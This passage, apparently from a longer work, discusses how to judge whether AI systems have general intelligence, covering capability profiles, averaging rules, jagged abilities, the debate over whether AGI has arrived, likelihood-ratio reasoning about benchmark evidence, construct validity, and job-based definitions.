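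Krakauer also removed the common factor to look for specialisation. School arithmetic scores then correlated positively with programming scores, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science, while most of the other correlations were negative. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because subtracting what five scores have in common leaves remainders that must roughly cancel out, so their correlations will average about −0.25 even without any specialisation. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairings are more interesting, but with 19 models they are only suggestive. He also reports that the common factor weakened among models released after September 2024, but he had complete data for only four of them.

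A model's abilities can be uneven even when there is a strong common factor across models. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on mathematics, and 2, 6 and 10 on running errands. The correlation is perfect, yet the best model is excellent at mathematics and very poor at errands. A common factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because if all of them score zero, there is no variation to explain. Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed that "AGI" should refer to the pattern of correlations instead of a level of ability. A group of weak models could show AGI in this sense, so this definition doesn't help us decide whether any of them has enough breadth and depth. To decide that, we need to compare their scores with a human standard, one ability at a time.

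### A definition based on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. More than thirty people wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the critics who say AGI has not arrived. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

To make this precise, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on correlations between test scores. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. The researchers chose ten broad areas, gave each 10 points, and specified tasks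 for the narrower abilities within each. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models.

| Area | Examples of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, discovering an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
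| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Thinking of uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising pictures, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
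| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, but some of its totals in other areas include parts where it scored zero. It got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts and neither of the 2 points for visual reasoning. The project's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the same totals, but a search found no scores for 2026 models. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the table illustrates the method better than it describes current systems.

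Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights, which they chose to reward breadth, are open to question. The weights make speed count as much as reasoning, so a model could gain up to 7 points just by doing simple things faster.

The human list of abilities may also not suit machines, because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll areas describe how people differ from one another. Ilić and Gignac expected their twelve tests to fall into four of the theory's groups, but the models' scores instead showed a general factor and one group that combined knowledge and reading. A machine's strengths may therefore be grouped differently from a person's, and a good score on a few tasks in one area may not reliably predict performance in the rest of that area. This matters less for the definition's main purpose, which is to check whether a machine can do what people can do, as long as the tasks within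 each area are varied enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a capability profile, which lists the score for each ability, as well as the total. Their example is a system that scores 90% in total but would have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores because this lets excellence in one area make up for complete failure in another. He proposes the generalised mean, a family of averages that differ in how severely they penalise unevenness. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

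Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. As p falls further, the mean approaches the lowest score.

A system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another has an arithmetic mean of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and a harmonic mean of 2/(1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18. The table compares this system with one that scores 0.4 on both abilities.

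| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The uneven system ranks higher by the arithmetic mean and lower by all the others, even though the test scores are the same. The choice of mean also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Raising the uneven system's weak score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to its arithmetic mean as raising its strong score from 0.9 to 1, but the first change raises its geometric mean from 0.30 to 0.42 and the second only to 0.32.

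Fourati applies these rules to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. For GPT-5, the arithmetic mean is 58%, the geometric mean is 16% and the harmonic mean is 0%. The arithmetic mean is one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues' current figure. For GPT-4, the three means are 27%, 0% and 0%. Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

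The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. He supports the overall figure of 24% by pointing to GPT-5's similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

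### When strength should offset weakness

Whether strength in one area should make up for weakness in another depends on how tasks combine the two. Suppose an assistant has a 0.9 chance of reading a contract correctly and a 0.1 chance of calculating a payment correctly, and that its mistakes are independent. If half of its tasks need only reading and half need only calculation, it succeeds 50% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of the two chances. If every task needs both, it succeeds only 9% of the time. The geometric mean of the two chances is 0.3, the square root of 0.09, so ranking assistants by geometric mean puts them in the same order as ranking them by success at tasks that need both abilities. If either ability is enough because a task can be solved in two ways, the assistant succeeds 91% of the time, and its weakness at calculation hardly matters.

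Real work includes all three kinds of task. Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematics needs reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and that understanding a film needs vision, hearing and working memory. Fourati is therefore right that a simple average is too generous to uneven systems. But a geometric mean of all ten areas is suitable only if typical tasks need all ten, and very few do. For example, a model can proofread a letter without remembering yesterday's conversation.

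Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would replace the question of intelligence with one about generality, which they define as a system's expected success across the tasks it may face. This definition requires neither a hidden capacity that explains the successes nor a fixed list of essential tasks. However, the choice of tasks can change the result, as Majumdar argued about AGI.

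Dhar and colleagues add that even a well-chosen average can mislead. Two systems may succeed equally often, although one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. They suggest plotting success against difficulty. A system whose success stays high and then drops sharply is predictable, since we can trust it with anything easier than what it has already done. We routinely make the same inference about people, as when we give an accountant a tax return without first checking that she can add.

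### Jagged intelligence and the claim that AGI came in 2023

Mitchell complains that the successes and failures of current AI don't follow this order. In The Yale Review, she calls this "jagged intelligence", meaning that systems do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. A model may outperform people at advanced mathematics and then get an elementary-school problem wrong, or summarise a real book accurately and then summarise a non-existent one just as confidently. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

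Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. This is compatible with the studies of common factors, in which models' scores predicted one another better than people's do, because those studies compare models with each other. They show that a model that outscores other models on one benchmark will probably outscore them on the next. Mitchell's point is about what we can infer from one success about the same model's other abilities. When a person solves an olympiad problem, we can be almost sure that she can work out her change in a shop, because people learn the easier skill first. A model may not learn them in that order. Mitchell also says that people who design tests for humans assume that nobody taking them has memorised thousands of books.

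Haznitrama and colleagues compared what people and models find difficult. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, in easier and harder versions, with text or pictures. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to find the same versions hard as people did. The other eight showed no such tendency, or did relatively better where people did worse. The human group had only eleven members, but the results for most of the models fit Mitchell's description. They also suggest that jaggedness may decrease as models improve.

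Whether abilities look uneven depends partly on who decides what is easy. A mathematician who can prove a difficult theorem probably can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, which a pocket calculator does instantly. If we ranked tasks by how easy they are for calculators, her abilities would look very uneven. Still, people are the standard example of general intelligence, and we have arranged most jobs around what people find easy. An assistant that fails at those things will be hard to rely on, whatever else it can do.

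Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. They based this on language models doing things that nobody had directly trained them to do, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that "we got AGI when we started to have language" and that generality and level are separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Predicting the next word is a single task, but a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well, and people can then ask it for an open-ended range of things.

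He and Mitchell can agree about every test result and still disagree about the word. He could say that jaggedness is variation in how well a model does different things and doesn't make the model less general. A four-year-old fails at most things adults do, but nobody calls her intelligence narrow. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a list of failures shows that a system is narrow. However, general intelligence usually means depth as well as breadth, and a system that attempts everything and does most of it badly lacks depth.

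Even the breadth of the 2023 models is open to dispute. GPT-4 could answer questions about almost anything, but only when both question and answer could be put into text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of zero for vision, hearing, memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning. These limits make it far less general than a typical adult, though still far more general than Deep Blue. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, has a different objection. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from much less reading, which would exclude a model that needed most of the internet to reach its level.

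### Gaps that tools can fill

Agüera y Arcas also points out that language models can now use other programs to compensate for their weaknesses. Similarly, a shopkeeper who is bad at mental arithmetic can use a calculator, and the weakness no longer matters much because she still knows which numbers to enter and notices when the answer is absurd. It would be strange to mark a model down for using a calculator unless the test was meant to measure arithmetic.

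Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts, and a model that invents facts can search for them. They argue that these methods hide a weakness without removing it. Rereading takes more time and computing power as the record grows, and they think it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A new employee who wrote down every instruction but never learned from any of them would have a similar problem. Her notebook would get her through the first day, but after six months she would spend most of each morning reading it and still lack the judgement her colleagues had gained from experience.

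A test used by Haznitrama and colleagues shows how to tell which weakness a tool has corrected. Participants open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so memory was their main difficulty and the record almost removed it. The models had the record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work with information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, which suggests that its problem was mainly reading the pictures. A program that turned pictures into text might solve that problem, but it would not help a model that still made mistakes when given the text.

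A weak ability is a more serious problem if other abilities depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A faulty fuel pump limits a car in this way, but a broken radio doesn't. Weak reasoning is like the faulty pump, because a system that reasons badly will also choose the wrong tool and misread its output. Slow reactions to a signal are more like the broken radio, at least for someone who wants help with an essay.

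Human profiles are a useful check on any rule for combining scores. Someone who can't hear might score zero for hearing and full marks for everything else. Her arithmetic mean would be 90%, but her geometric mean would be zero, or about 25% if the zero were replaced with the same tiny number that gave GPT-5 its 16%. Fourati writes that a system that fails completely in memory or perception can't count as general. Applied to people, this rule would deny general intelligence to many who plainly have it. He may reply that extreme unevenness usually impairs people. It often does, but we distinguish having a disability from lacking intelligence.

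The arithmetic total also sets a standard that many intelligent people would not meet. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the areas, not just anyone with a degree. An adult with an otherwise perfect score would lose 2 points if she had forgotten her calculus, and 1 more if she couldn't keep a beat. A machine could therefore fall short of 100% for reasons that we would never count against a person's intelligence.

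A fairer rule might set a minimum only for abilities that many others depend on, such as reasoning, and let strengths offset weaknesses elsewhere. Long-term memory storage would be the hardest ability to classify under this rule. Henry Molaison remained intelligent without it, so scoring zero on it doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence. But he needed other people's care for the rest of his life, and a machine that lacks it may be able to answer very hard questions but not learn a job.

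## How evidence from many tests adds up

People can agree on all of a machine's test scores and still disagree about how likely it is, given those scores, that the machine has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the evidence is already strong enough to conclude that the leading language models have it. Maudlin, Vannacci, Feser and Marcus criticise this article, and Daily Nous quotes its view of method: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." How fast the evidence accumulates depends on how the tests relate to one another and on whether anyone has left out the failures.

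### The argument of Chen and colleagues

The article starts from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It sorts the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an announcement for the University of California. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have general intelligence, although none of them knows everything or can do every task.
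2. We infer that other people have it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should apply the same standard to machines.
4. The evidence forms three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.
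5. Leading language models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels, and hardly any human being reaches the superhuman one.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of the models' success.
7. Therefore, leading language models have general intelligence.

The article sets aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, not even people. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, sees this as the important step. Turing had a clear idea of a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, but Easwaran isn't convinced that Turing would have said anything similar about intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the article, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that machines have it in one sense but not in another.

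The premise about human beings is fairly safe, because breadth doesn't require a single underlying capacity. If human intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, that causes more trouble later in the argument, because a machine may match people on some of those abilities and not on others.

Feser objects that the definition may be circular. People often use "cognitive" for tasks that require intelligence, and if the word has that meaning here, the definition explains intelligence in terms of itself. Chen and colleagues could avoid this by listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten areas, but they would then have to defend the list.

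### Embodiment, agency and learning

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Hawking did have a body. He understands the critics to mean that a system needs to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it to have general intelligence.

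The examples show that someone can be intelligent without moving much. They don't show that a mind could become intelligent without ever having acted on anything, since Hawking grew up walking and handling objects, and the alien presumably had a similar history. But this is a question about how intelligence arises. If a machine acquired the same abilities another way, it would still have them without a body. A critic who thinks it can't have acquired them should be able to name the missing ability, perhaps judging whether a sofa will fit round a corner, and then we can test for it.

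On agency, the article concedes that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that general intelligence includes coping with situations in which nobody has specified the task. In the commenter's view, a system that can't decide what is worth doing has only a set of skills, and the general intelligence belongs to the person who chooses among them. The commenter adds that people believed the oracle had a god's purposes and was silent by choice.

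This objection doesn't distinguish between choosing an ultimate aim and choosing the steps towards it. An assistant who never suggests a project may lack ambition, but we wouldn't call her unintelligent if she could organise a conference when asked. To do that, she must set many smaller goals, such as finding a hall before inviting the speakers. If someone else had to give her each of these, most of the intelligence would be theirs. So general intelligence seems to require choosing the steps towards a given aim, but not choosing the aim itself. Another commenter on Leiter Reports notes that newer models do set themselves subgoals, and return to them after a dead end.

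Critics also say that language models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of their chess, but if both had to learn an unfamiliar game in a few days, we would expect the faster learner to do better, and coping with the unfamiliar is a large part of general intelligence. It is therefore fairer to judge a language model by how quickly, once trained, it learns a new task from a few examples than by how much text it was trained on.

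### Whether the same standard means the same evidence

The article says that models already exceed what we demand of people, since "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence". We do accept weaker evidence for people, but we already know a great deal about them before we test them, including that one of their abilities is a good guide to the rest. A bank requires all banknotes to be genuine, but its clerks look longer at notes from a town full of forgers. Similarly, we can apply one standard to people and machines and still ask for more evidence from machines, for the reasons Maudlin gives about their origin.

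A commenter on Leiter Reports complains that comparing a model with a person is also unfair because the model has memory, data and energy that no person has. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Extra resources don't disqualify a performance, and we don't think less of a historian for having an excellent memory. But they do make it more likely that the model relied on recall, which is a reason to prefer tests where memory helps little.

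The claim that models have reached the expert level also needs qualifying. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs the blog, reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their training on written opinions, which often leave out the judge's real reasons. Another commenter replies that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. He may be right, but the finding still counts against the claim that models do expert work in law, and a high mark in a law exam would not have revealed it.

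It also matters which machine passed which test. GPT-4.5 did best in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, while a version of Gemini won the olympiad gold. Together, these results don't show that either model has both abilities. Chen and colleagues' argument works best for a single model that has taken all the tests.

The final step, inferring that intelligence is the best explanation, depends on the rival explanations. Memorised answers could explain a high score on an old benchmark but not a proof of a new theorem. A special-purpose program could explain good chess but not both good chess and good conversation. A sceptic can offer a different explanation for each success, and each may be plausible, but the more explanations she needs, the less likely they are all true. Her case is stronger if one explanation covers many successes, and the "statistical approximation" objection is an attempt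 to provide one.

### Updating by likelihood ratios

Probability theory gives a way to combine such evidence. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that an intelligent machine would pass a certain test 80% of the time and an unintelligent one 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. To update, we multiply the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio:

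odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If several tests are independent, we multiply by each ratio in turn. Tests are independent here if, once we know whether the machine is intelligent, knowing its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another.

Imagine two observers of the same machine. One is undecided and starts at odds of 1:1, while the other is very sceptical and starts at 1:1000. Both accept that each test has a ratio of 4, and the machine passes all of them.

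| Independent tests passed | Combined ratio | Undecided observer | Sceptical observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1:1 (50%) | 1:1000 (0.1%) |
| 1 | 4 | 4:1 (80%) | 1:250 (0.4%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1000:1 (99.9%) | about 1:1 (51%) |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 1,000,000:1 (99.9999%) | about 1000:1 (99.9%) |

A ratio of 4 is modest, so a single pass barely changes the sceptic's view, but ten passes leave her nearly certain. After five, the two observers still disagree about as much as they did at the start. The sceptic now thinks the odds are about even, while the other observer is almost sure, although neither has made a mistake. After ten, their odds still differ by a factor of a thousand, but both are so confident that the difference would affect few, if any, decisions.

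The calculation won't change everyone's mind. Someone who gives the hypothesis no chance will stay at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Feser takes roughly this position on computers. Someone else may think an unintelligent machine would pass just as often as an intelligent one, which makes every ratio 1 and leaves her estimate unchanged. That is a reasonable view of a particular test if she can say why, but less reasonable if she adopts it only after the machine has passed.

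The observers must also mean the same thing by "intelligent". If one requires six of the ten abilities in the earlier illustration and the other requires nine, they are updating on different hypotheses and may never agree.

Nobody knows the ratios exactly, because nobody has a large sample of machines already known to be intelligent or unintelligent. But we can often tell which of two tests has the higher ratio. For example, a test with new problems has a higher ratio than one with published problems, because new problems make a machine with memorised answers less likely to pass and barely change an intelligent machine's chance of passing.

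### Shared flaws and missing failures

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that the tests are independent. Suppose that five benchmarks are so alike that any machine passes either all of them or none. An intelligent machine then passes all five 80% of the time and an unintelligent one 20% of the time, so the five passes together have a ratio of 4, the same as one pass. The undecided observer should therefore be at 4:1 rather than 1000:1, and the sceptic at 1:250 rather than even odds.

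Even a small chance of a shared flaw limits what a set of tests can show. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unintelligent machine would pass every test in a set because the answers had leaked into its training data. An intelligent machine can't pass more than 100% of the time, so the combined ratio can't exceed 100, however many tests from the same source are added. The sceptic who began at 1:1000 could never get past 1:10. A second set with the same small risk of an unrelated flaw could raise the limit to 100 × 100, or 10,000, and bring her to 10:1 in favour.

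Leaving out failures can mislead readers even more. With the same figures, an intelligent machine fails a test 20% of the time and an unintelligent one 80% of the time, so a failure has a ratio of 1/4 and cancels one pass. A machine that passes seven tests out of ten has a combined ratio of 4⁷ × (1/4)³, which is 256. If its makers announce only the seven passes, readers who trust them will calculate 4⁷, or 16,384.

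In a worse case, an unintelligent machine takes 25 tests and passes five, as we would expect from a 20% pass rate. The full record counts against its being intelligent by about a billion to one, but the five passes alone would suggest odds of about 1000:1 in favour. A reader who knows how many tests there were can correct for this. An unintelligent machine would pass at least five of the 25 about 58% of the time, and an intelligent one would almost always do so. Learning that the machine's makers can name five successes should therefore less than double the reader's odds that it is intelligent. Jones and Bergen let their readers make this sort of allowance by reporting that they chose their persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

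A failure doesn't always cancel a pass. On a hard test that 40% of intelligent machines and 10% of unintelligent ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by 4, but a failure multiplies them only by 60/90, or two-thirds. Making a revolutionary scientific discovery is such a hard test that failing it is almost no evidence against intelligence, so Chen and colleagues can reasonably treat their superhuman level as optional. On an easy test that 98% of intelligent machines and half of unintelligent ones pass, a pass roughly doubles the odds, while a failure divides them by 25, which outweighs two passes that each multiply them by 4.

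This is why critics collect silly mistakes. A commenter on Leiter Reports describes a test in which the economist Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. The possums were quite good, but the word "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter suspects that developers had attached a separate image program that the model couldn't control well. If so, an intelligent machine might fail the test fairly often, and the failure would be weaker evidence against intelligence than it looks.

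### Whether the tests measure intelligence

Psychologists faced the problem of related tests long before AI researchers did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered how to show that a test measures something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. They called such a thing a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to. Since nobody can compare scores with the construct itself, they proposed stating how the construct should relate to other things and checking whether the scores behave accordingly. For instance, people who score high on an anxiety test should sleep worse before an exam, and should not simply have larger vocabularies. Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of expected relations a nomological network.

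Freiesleben (2026) recommends this approach for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He compares it with the stricter view that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. That view is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers have so far traced the mechanisms of only fairly narrow abilities. He advises researchers to describe the network before writing the benchmark, starting with the best theory of human abilities and revising it if machines turn out to differ. Otherwise they may test whichever part of reasoning has the most convenient data and call the result "reasoning". People who read that a model reasons well will then expect it to do everything they would expect from a person who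 reasons well.

Agreement between tests isn't enough by itself to show that they measure intelligence. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) imagines a new benchmark called IntelliBench, whose creators point out that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on theirs. This supports IntelliBench if the older benchmarks measure intelligence, but counts against it if they measure something else, which might be only the size of the model and the amount of its training data.

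Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, to check whether tests agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. For example, we might test models' mathematics and their knowledge of law, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that experts mark. The mathematics scores from the two methods should agree closely (convergent validity), and they should agree better with each other than with the law scores (discriminant validity). If the multiple-choice mathematics scores instead agree best with the multiple-choice law scores, they partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

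Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this test to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and compared how each one ranked the models. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves. Of the capabilities they studied, only summarising could be distinguished from the others by how its benchmarks ranked the models.

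A further comparison covered benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. A shared subject and a shared format each predicted agreement between benchmarks, but format predicted it about twice as strongly. Benchmarks marked by another language model tended to agree with one another whatever their subject. One well-known benchmark for social bias produced rankings of models closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. For instance, one question is who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or may just have failed to notice that the text doesn't contain the answer.

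Part of this is compatible with a general ability, since a strong common factor would also make knowledge and reasoning hard to separate, and Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't account for one. A common factor explains the effect of format less easily. Because of that effect, ten successes on similar-looking questions should count as fewer than ten, though the study doesn't show how many fewer.

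These problems are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and warned that weak links between tasks and what they claim to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims. But psychology is an imperfect model to follow. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists carry out the checks Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Even a famous human test may therefore measure people poorly, and giving it to a machine doesn't settle what the machine's score means.

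### Perrin and the reality of atoms

The classic case of different methods agreeing comes from physics. Around 1900, some distinguished scientists still regarded atoms and molecules as a useful fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. In one experiment, he mixed tiny grains of resin into water and counted them under a microscope at different heights. The grains thin out towards the top, as air does up a mountain, and he calculated Avogadro's number from how quickly they thinned. In another, he tracked how far single grains moved as the surrounding molecules knocked them about.

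Other scientists had calculated the number from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the helium that radium gives off. In a 1913 book, Perrin listed thirteen results, all between roughly 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist and one of the best-known doubters of atoms, had accepted them by 1909, after the early experiments on the moving grains and others on electrically charged gases.

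The agreement was so persuasive because it was unlikely to happen by chance. If molecules did not exist and each of the other twelve methods had, for illustration, a one-in-ten chance of landing near the first result, the chance of all twelve doing so would be one in a trillion. The methods also shared few possible sources of error. A mistake about the colour of the sky would not affect a count of resin grains, so a doubter would have had to explain nearly every result by a separate coincidence.

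Tests of machines provide weaker combined evidence than Perrin's measurements did for molecules. His methods all estimated one number, and the theory required the results to agree. No theory of intelligence predicts a machine's score in conversation from its score in mathematics, so agreement between the two is less surprising and is weaker evidence. Perrin's hypothesis was also more definite, because whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on how many abilities are enough. Finally, companies work hard to make their models pass tests, whereas nobody had designed the sky or the resin to give the right answer.

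Researchers can come closer to Perrin's case when they test one ability at a time. The small network's success on unseen clock-arithmetic sums and an examination of its internals pointed to the same conclusion, and it is hard to think of a single flaw that would have made both results misleading. Researchers would need many more such pairs of results to support a claim about general intelligence.

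### The Rio scale

Astronomers have had to decide how seriously to take claims about intelligence that nobody can inspect. In 2000, Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed the Rio Scale, named after the city where they presented it, to rate announcements that someone has detected extraterrestrial intelligence. The rating runs from 0 to 10 and is roughly a score for how important the discovery would be if it were genuine, multiplied by an estimate of how credible it is. A message addressed to the Earth from a nearby star would be very important, but it would still rate close to 0 if the only evidence were one unrepeated recording by an amateur. Astronomers can revise the rating as other telescopes confirm the signal or fail to find it.

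Announcements about AI would benefit from the same separation of importance and credibility. Chen and colleagues' three levels measure how impressive an achievement is, but not how sure we are that it happened as described. The claim that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems would have scored high for importance, but it lost credibility when the solutions turned out to be already in print. Gemini's olympiad gold was more credible from the start, because the problems were new and the competition's own markers had graded the answers.

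More observations can also lower a rating. In 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a research student at Cambridge, noticed radio pulses that repeated every 1.3 seconds, and her group half-jokingly named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". She soon found a second source in a different part of the sky. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to us in the same way, but a type of natural object could easily occur in many places. The pulses came from spinning neutron stars, now called pulsars. Similarly, if a tiny program that can do nothing else passes a test, every other machine's pass on that test is weaker evidence of intelligence.

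Rio scale ratings rest on expert judgement rather than measured probability, and the importance of a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. The main difference from AI is that astronomers don't know what sent a signal, but would take it for granted that the sender was intelligent if they could rule out nature and human interference. With a chatbot, we know what sent the message and are asking whether it is intelligent. Human interference is also a much bigger problem with chatbots, because a language model learnt nearly everything it says from human writing. A radio telescope picks up human transmissions by accident, and astronomers can point it elsewhere to check. Chatbot testers have the advantage that they can ask another question whenever they like.

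## Effects on work, science and the economy as evidence

Several researchers would judge machines by the work they complete, the money they earn or the discoveries they make, much as an employer considers a candidate's earlier jobs as well as her exam results. Real work has no answer key that could leak into the training data, and it combines abilities that benchmarks test separately. But the results of real work also depend on customers, colleagues, laws and luck, so it is harder to tell how much of a success is due to the machine.

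### Tests based on jobs and money

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion of measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine that handles only text could not do them all. Nilsson did not say who would judge whether work is acceptable, but employers already do this every day. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), he later required only the potential to automate jobs. A machine able to do a receptionist's job would therefore count even if a hotel kept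 its receptionist because guests liked her.

OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a stricter standard of quality, since the machine has to beat people and not just satisfy an employer. The definition leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and doesn't say who decides whether a system qualifies. *Why there is no AGI*, a post in the personal newsletter natlikethat, says that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI, but that the two companies removed this clause in April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to check, but they don't show intelligence by themselves, since Saudi Aramco has made more than $100 billion in a year by selling oil.

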